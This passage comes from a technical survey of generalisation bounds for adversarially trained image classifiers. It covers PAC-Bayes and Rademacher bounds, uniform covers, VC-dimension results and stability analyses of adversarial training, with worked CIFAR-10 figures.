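| Robust bound, adversarial training | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |
| Robust bound divided by clean bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

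The gap is a difference between two proportions and cannot exceed 1, so all six bounds are vacuous, meaning that they exclude no possible value of the gap. The paper's table has no values for the bound by Farnia and colleagues. More data would lower the bounds only very slowly, because the main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With the same weights and threshold, bringing the robust bound for CIFAR-10 down to 1 would take about $1.8\times10^{26}$ images.

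Smaller weight norms could not rescue the bound either. If $\gamma$ is at or above the ceiling on robust margins given earlier, $2(B+\varepsilon)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$, then $\hat R_\gamma=1$. If it is below, then $(B+\varepsilon)^2\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2/\gamma^2$ is greater than ¼. The sum in $\Phi$ is at least $d$, so even without the hidden constant the main term is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^3h\ln(dh)}{4m}}$$

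For a fully connected network with 19 layers, 512 units per layer and 50,000 training examples, this is 12.7. The bound is therefore vacuous for every setting of the weights, and would remain so with fewer than about 8 million examples. Replacing $h\ln(dh)$ with the number of classes, ten, reduces the value to 0.59, so the change that Liang and colleagues propose would matter if it could be proved for such networks. It would not be enough for the networks in the table, where the CIFAR-10 figure would be about 20 times smaller but still in the billions.

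#### What vacuous bounds can explain

A vacuous bound can still be informative if it is larger for networks with larger gaps. The six cases in the table form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the case with the larger bound also has the larger measured gap. Most of this agreement comes from differences between the data sets. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Kim and colleagues compared, the product of the spectral norms was almost uncorrelated with the robust gap.

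Xiao and colleagues use the bounds to explain why the robust gap is larger than the clean one. Earlier robust bounds contained extra terms, such as $C$, that had no counterpart in clean bounds and could have accounted for the larger gap. The new proof gives a valid bound without them. The remaining differences are the small change from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$, the smaller margins under attack, and the larger spectral complexity of adversarially trained weights. Xiao and colleagues think the likely cause is this larger spectral complexity, measured relative to the margin.

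The first part of this argument is convincing, but the second is only a hypothesis. An upper bound billions of times above the true gap can rise for reasons unrelated to the gap. In deep networks, the bound is also very sensitive to small changes. If the spectral norm of each of 19 layers rises by 22%, with the threshold and the ratios in $\Phi$ unchanged, the bound becomes about 45 times larger, which matches its increase on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice, for both clean and attacked inputs, and call the problem open.

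#### Bounds for randomised classifiers

Much of the looseness comes from the step to a single network, which requires noise too small to move a robust margin by $\gamma/2$ on any input. A randomised classifier avoids this step by drawing new weights from $Q$ for each prediction. The PAC-Bayes theorem then applies directly with $\gamma=0$, and the noise can be as large as the training accuracy allows. For example, a divergence of 5,000 with 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$ limits the gap to about 22 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues cite Mustafa and colleagues (2023) for a non-vacuous bound of this kind for stochastic neural networks.

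Such a bound needs neither the key lemma nor the $\kappa$ assumption. It also covers algorithmic attack sets, as long as the attack's result depends only on the weights and the example. With a fixed ball, $R_0(Q)$ is the loss against an adversary who sees the random weights before choosing the perturbation, so the guarantee also holds against an adversary who must choose without seeing them. The guarantee does not extend to the single network at the centre of $Q$, which developers usually deploy.

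## Bounds from the complexity of the robust loss class and the stability of training

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much noise a trained network's weights can tolerate, complexity bounds on how flexible a whole class of classifiers is, and stability bounds on how much one training example can change the trained model.

### Fitting random signs

Give each of the $m$ training examples a random sign $\xi_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of losses measures how well the best member of the class can match these signs:

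$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal L)=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\sup_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

The class $\mathcal L$ contains one loss function for each permitted setting of the weights. If it has only one member, the complexity is zero, because the signs cancel on average. If its members can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, some member always has a loss of 1 exactly where the signs are positive, so the complexity is ½. Chu describes a class with large complexity as able to fit arbitrary noise.

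For the robust gap, each loss is a worst case over the attack set, $\tilde\ell_w(x,y)=\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f_w(x'),y)$. Yin and colleagues observe that the standard theorem still applies, because the worst case of a bounded loss is another bounded loss. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all weights satisfy

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde\ell_w(x,y)\big]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde\ell_w(x_i,y_i)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

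With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.018, so the bound depends mostly on the complexity. The theorem bounds $R_0-\hat R_\gamma$ when applied to the ramp loss of the robust margin. The ramp is never steeper than $1/\gamma$, so the complexity of the losses is at most $1/\gamma$ times the complexity of the robust margins.

Up to constants, the complexity is also a lower bound on the largest gap in the class, but training may never produce the classifier with that gap.

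### Linear classifiers

For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the robust margin under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is $y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Multiplying by the random signs and averaging gives

$$\langle w,u\rangle-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1,\qquad u=\frac1m\sum_i\xi_iy_ix_i,\qquad v=\frac1m\sum_i\xi_i$$

Suppose the class contains all weights with $\|w\|_p\le W$, and let $n$ be the number of input values.

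1. The term $\langle w,u\rangle$ does not involve the attack. Its largest value, averaged over the signs, is the clean complexity $\mathfrak R_S$.
2. The number $v$ is an average of random signs, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt m$. Whenever $v$ is negative, weights with a larger $\ell_1$ norm fit the signs better. On average this adds at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt m)$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm in the class.
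3. The largest $\ell_1$ norm is $Wn^{1-1/p}$, which occurs when all the weights have the same absolute value.

The robust complexity is therefore at most

$$\mathfrak R_S+\frac{\varepsilon W n^{1-1/p}}{2\sqrt m}$$

Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this form with a slightly larger constant. They also showed that the robust complexity is at least as large as the clean complexity, and that the dependence on $n$ is unavoidable unless $p=1$.

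Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm, where the factor becomes $\max(1,\,n^{1-1/r-1/p})$. The factor is 1 when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. With 3,072 input values, an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights gives a factor of 1 against $\ell_2$ attacks and about 55 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend matching the penalty on the weights to the attack, with an $\ell_1$ penalty for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, an $\ell_1$ penalty reduced the robust gap, and the gap grew with the number of input values.

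For ordinary images the extra term is small, even with the factor of 55. Suppose the pixel values of each CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5, which gives the image an $\ell_2$ norm of about 27.7. With an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights, the clean complexity is then at least $19.6\,W/\sqrt m$, and an attack with budget 8/255 adds at most $0.87\,W/\sqrt m$, less than 5% of the clean complexity. Increasing the resolution would not change this ratio, because the norm of an image also grows like $\sqrt n$. The dimension matters more for inputs whose norm stays fixed as $n$ grows.

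### Why the worst case blocks the layer-by-layer argument

Deep networks have no closed form for the robust margin, so the proof has to measure complexity another way. The clean bound by Bartlett and colleagues uses a cover, a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\tau$ of one on the list, measured on the training sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and $m$ training examples, a list of $N$ functions has a complexity of at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. With 50,000 examples, even a list of a million functions has a complexity of at most about 0.024.

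The clean proof builds its list one layer at a time. The first layer receives the training images, which form a fixed matrix $X$. Maurey's sparsification lemma then covers the products $WX$ for all weight matrices $W$ whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $a$:

1. Any such $W$ is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, equal to $a$ or $-a$. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $h$ outputs, there are $2nh$ of these matrices.
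2. Draw $k$ of them at random, using the same weights, and take their average $W'$. If $X$ has Frobenius norm $b$, the typical distance between $W'X$ and $WX$ is at most $ab/\sqrt k$.
3. About $k=a^2b^2/\tau^2$ draws therefore give an accuracy of $\tau$. There are at most $(2nh)^k$ possible averages, so $\ln N\le k\ln(2nh)$.

The number of inputs and the width appear only inside a logarithm. Each first layer on the list gives a fixed matrix of inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies to the second layer, and so on.

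Under attack, the altered images depend on all the weights. Changing the third layer can change the worst image, and therefore the input to the first layer, so there is no fixed $X$ to start from.

Some researchers replace the worst-case loss with an easier one. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. Their theorem bounds the robust error, but its training term counts every example that the upper bound fails to certify by a margin of more than $\gamma$, so this term can be much larger than $\hat R_\gamma$. Wu and Li add a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. This penalty controls only a first-order approximation of the worst-case loss, so a small penalty does not guarantee a small robust error at a fixed budget.

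Other papers kept the worst-case loss and accepted looser bounds. For one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues obtained an extra factor of about $\sqrt{nh}$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. They also proposed replacing this factor with a count of the distinct patterns of active units at the worst perturbations. A 2022 bound by some of the *Bridging the Gap* researchers covers the weight matrices rather than their products with the inputs, which adds a factor of the width. Mustafa and colleagues, also in 2022, covered the ball of perturbations with a grid and treated every grid point as extra data. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $n$, so even its logarithm adds a factor of at least $\sqrt{dn}$ for a network with $d$ layers.

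### Uniform covers

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues adapt Maurey's lemma to adversarial attacks. Like the PAC-Bayes proof, theirs starts from the fact that the worst-case losses of two networks differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at some altered input. That input depends on both networks, so they introduce a uniform cover, a list of weight matrices that works for every input a layer could receive.

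Their definition allows the choice of $W'$ from the list to depend on the input. The proof needs a single $W'$ for all inputs, because the altered input depends on which $W'$ we choose. By Maurey's lemma, an average $W'$ of $k$ matrices can be within $a/\sqrt k$ of $W$ in Frobenius norm, so $W'X$ is within $ab/\sqrt k$ of $WX$ for every $X$ of norm at most $b$. The list is no longer than before, so the attack enlarges the cover only through the size of the inputs.

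The resulting bound is

$$R_0-\hat R_\gamma\le\tilde O\left(\frac{D\prod_{k=1}^d s_k}{\gamma\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^d\Big(\frac{a_k}{s_k}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the largest $\ell_2$ norm of an altered training input, $s_k$ bounds the spectral norm of layer $k$'s weight matrix, and $a_k$ bounds the sum of the absolute values of that matrix's entries. The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Replacing $D$ with the largest clean norm $B$ gives the clean bound from the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper. The second version uses a smaller matrix norm, but its cover depends on the data and does not extend to attacked inputs.

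The theorem assumes independent examples, norm limits chosen before seeing the data, and activation functions that have bounded slope and map zero to zero. It covers any fixed attack set whose members have bounded norm.

The table compares the bounds for worst-case losses. The last column omits constants and uses 3,072 input values, 512 units per layer and, for bounds that depend on depth, 19 layers.

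| Bound | Networks | Extra factor over the clean bound | Size of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, general case | one hidden layer | $\sqrt{nh}$ | 1,250 |
| Covering the weights, 2022 | any depth | $h$ | 510 |
| Covering the perturbations, 2022 | any depth | at least $\sqrt{dn}$ | 240 |
| *Bridging the Gap* | any depth | $D/B$ | close to 1 |

The new bound in the last row is consistent with Yin and colleagues' lower bound for networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which contains the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/m}$. The new bound contains the same term because $D$ can be as large as $B+\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

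The new bound is still far too large to predict a gap. For 19 layers, each with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and random Gaussian weights, $a_k/s_k$ is about 4,600 per layer, and the sum in the bound, raised to the power 3/2, is about 380,000. Dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives about 1,700. As with the PAC-Bayes bound, the remaining factor, $D\prod s_k/\gamma$, can't usefully be below ½, because every training example would then count as an error, so the bound is at least 850.

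Xiao and colleagues show that the best available upper bounds for standard and robust generalisation are nearly identical at the same weight norms. They conclude that the complexity of the two is also nearly identical, but bounds this loose can agree even when the true gaps differ by a factor of five, as they did in the VGG-19 experiments on CIFAR-10.

Chu reaches a similar conclusion by bounding the difference between the robust and clean complexities directly. In the experiments, this difference did not grow rapidly with width, depth or input dimension. However, the paper's worst-case generalisation bound shrinks only like $m^{-1/n}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the input dimension, so halving the bound for inputs with 3,072 values would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data.

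### Finite attack sets and finite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough data will make the gap small for every classifier in the class.

Attias and colleagues extend this guarantee to attack sets with at most $k$ members. To get within $\alpha$ of the lowest robust error that any mixture of classifiers can achieve, with probability $1-\delta$, their learner needs on the order of

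$$\frac1{\alpha^2}\Big(k\ln(k)\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

examples, where $\mathcal H$ is the class of classifiers in the mixture. An earlier bound by Feige and colleagues grew like $1/\alpha^4$ and required $\mathcal H$ to be finite. At $\alpha=0.05$, the change from $1/\alpha^4$ to $1/\alpha^2$ reduces that factor from 160,000 to 400. For the 25 image shifts described earlier, $k\ln k$ is about 80.

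For single classifiers, a counting argument gives a milder dependence on $k$. The robust errors on $m$ examples depend only on the predictions at $mk$ altered inputs. A class of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most $(emk/V)^V$ patterns of predictions on these inputs, and the logarithm of this number grows only with $\ln k$. Neither argument covers a norm ball, because it contains infinitely many points.

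When attack sets are very large, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that low robust training error leads to low robust test error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that some classes can be learned only if the learner may output a predictor from outside the class. Awasthi and colleagues take this work as a reason to doubt that the VC dimension explains robust generalisation.

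This can happen, for example, with 30 inputs, all of class 1, and one classifier for every choice of 10 of them, which makes about 30 million classifiers. Each classifier assigns one altered version of each of its 10 inputs to class 2 and everything else to class 1. No two classifiers misclassify the same altered version, so the VC dimension is only 1. Under attack, however, each classifier fails on exactly its own 10 inputs.

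Suppose the data come from 20 of the 30 inputs, all equally likely. The classifier assigned to the other 10 has a robust error of zero, but a learner that has seen only 10 of the 20 can't identify it. If the learner picks a classifier that withstands attacks on every input seen so far, the 10 inputs it fails on are among the 20 unseen ones, half of which belong to the distribution. The robust training error is then zero, while the robust test error is 25% on average. For any fixed number of training examples, the same problem occurs in a large enough version of this example. A predictor that always answers "class 1" never fails, but it is not in the hypothesis class.

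### Cases where a gap is unavoidable

Schmidt and colleagues study two classes that each follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of the theorem, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary classification, but robust classification needs on the order of $\sqrt n$.

To see why, let $n=10{,}000$ and let the clouds have centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1. Each entry of an example has noise with standard deviation 5. A linear classifier has weights $w$ equal to the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The attack has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5.

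| | 1 training example | 25 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean margin on new data | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 2,550 | 710 |
| Reduction by the attack, $0.5\,\|w\|_1$ | 20,350 | 5,830 |
| Average robust margin | −10,350 | 4,170 |

One example is enough to classify nearly all clean inputs correctly, because the noise in $w$ mostly cancels in the score. But the $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values, so the noise does not cancel there, and the attack succeeds on almost every new input. With 25 examples, the noise in $w$ is small enough for nearly all new inputs to withstand the attack. The number of examples needed for this grows with the variance of the noise, whereas one example can still be enough for clean inputs when that variance is of order $\sqrt n$.

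The classifier trained on one example has a robust margin of about 240,000 on that example. Its robust training error is zero and its robust test error is close to 1, so the gap is almost as large as possible. The theorem establishes such a difference in data requirements for one family of distributions, but we cannot infer from it how closely photographs resemble that family.

Noisy labels can also force a gap. The lower bound derived earlier, from *Does Order Matter* (February 2026), guarantees a gap for sufficiently smooth regression models whose clean training error is below the noise level.

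The paper combines this with the Rademacher bound. The complexity limits the gap from above, so any class that contains such an overfitted model must have a complexity of at least about half the guaranteed gap. But the complexity of functions with a fixed slope limit shrinks as the training set grows, so the slope must grow at least like $m^{1/n}$ to keep fitting the noise. This growth is very slow in high dimensions. With 3,072 input values, doubling the data raises $m^{1/n}$ by about 0.02%.

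The theorem assumes squared loss, but a similar result holds for classification. If a share $q$ of labels is wrong at random, with $q$ at most one half, no classifier can have a robust error below $q$ on new data. A classifier with zero robust training error therefore has a gap of at least $q$. With 1% wrong labels, this lower bound is one percentage point, far below the gaps of around 50 points on CIFAR-10.

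### The stability of adversarial training

Complexity bounds cover every classifier in a class, including those that training never reaches, whereas stability bounds use the training algorithm. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in expected loss, on any input, between models trained on two sets that differ in a single example. The expected gap is then at most $\Delta$. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the original example is new data for the second model, and the two models' expected losses on it differ by at most $\Delta$.

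Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, apply this to losses measured under a named attack $J$, which returns the altered input $J(x;w)$. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes this loss directly and also moves the altered input. They measure the second effect by the expansiveness of the attack:

$$q_c(J)=\sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|w-w'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;w)-J(x;w')\|}{\|w-w'\|}$$

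The constant $c$ excludes very small changes in the weights, so the expansiveness stays finite even if the attacked input jumps as the weights change. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the attacked input moved 100 times as far as the weight.

Expansiveness enters the bound twice. In evaluation, it determines how differently the attack treats two similar models. In training, it determines how fast two similar models drift apart, because each weight update uses the gradient at an altered input. If $\pi$ is the training attack, the average distance between the two sets of trained weights after $T$ steps is at most

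$$\frac{2L_W}{m\beta}\sum_{t=0}^T\Big(2+\frac{q_c(\pi)\,\Gamma_X}{\beta}\Big)^t$$

where $L_W$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $\beta$ and $\Gamma_X$ limit how fast its gradient changes with the weights and the input.

For a fixed number of steps, this distance shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Tian and Mao count this as an advantage over earlier stability bounds for adversarial training, some of which contain terms that do not shrink with more data. But the sum at least doubles with every step, even without an attack. Two hundred passes through 50,000 images, one image at a time as the theorem assumes, take ten million steps, so the bound is too large to be informative for such a run. Tian and Mao obtain a bound that does not grow with $T$ only for strongly convex losses and attacks with low expansiveness, and the losses of deep networks are not strongly convex.

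If the attack is exact, the key lemma from the PAC-Bayes proof applies and removes the evaluation half of the problem. Expansiveness in training still matters, because the weight updates depend on where the altered inputs are.

### The sign step and robust overfitting

PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a change from 0.000001 to −0.000001 reverses the step in that coordinate. For this attack, Tian and Mao's upper bound on the generalisation gap approaches a constant proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, rather than zero, as the training set grows. They attribute robust overfitting to the sign function, but the gap itself could still shrink to zero because their result only bounds it from above.

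They tested the idea by replacing the sign of each gradient entry $g$ with $\tanh(sg)$, a smooth function that approaches the sign as $s$ grows. For $g=0.01$, its value is about 0.1 when $s=10$ and 1 when $s=100{,}000$. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with smaller $s$ had smaller gaps on clean images, under the attack used in training and under sign-based PGD. Robust overfitting appeared at $s=100{,}000$ but not at $s=10$. The gaps followed similar trends on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

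The smooth attacks were also weaker. Networks trained with a small $s$ or with the raw gradient often failed under sign-based PGD even on their own training images, so their small gaps came partly from high training error. Clean test error fell as $s$ decreased, which Tian and Mao read as a sign that adversarial training need not harm clean accuracy. But training against a weaker attack is closer to ordinary training, so we would expect the same improvement even if expansiveness played no part.

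A second set of experiments used a family of attacks indexed by $p$. Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given $\ell_p$ length, then projects the result back into the $\ell_\infty$ ball. At $p=1$ only one input value changes per step, at $p=2$ the step follows the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, and at $p=\infty$ it is the sign step. Tian and Mao prove that if every gradient entry has size at least $r$, the step's maximum sensitivity to the gradient is at least $1/(rn^{1/p})$. For CIFAR-10 this bound is 3,072 times larger at $p=\infty$ than at $p=1$. The measured gaps also tended to grow with $p$, and nearly all exceeded 30 points for $p\ge1.3$.

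The sign function can't be the whole explanation, because the attack at $p=2$ does not use it. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting under $\ell_2$ attacks, although on CIFAR-10 it was milder than under $\ell_\infty$. Discontinuous steps remain a plausible cause, but sign-based PGD was also the strongest attack in the family, so these experiments do not separate the effect of expansiveness from that of strength. Separating them would require two training attacks that find equally small margins but differ in how far their altered inputs move when the weights change.
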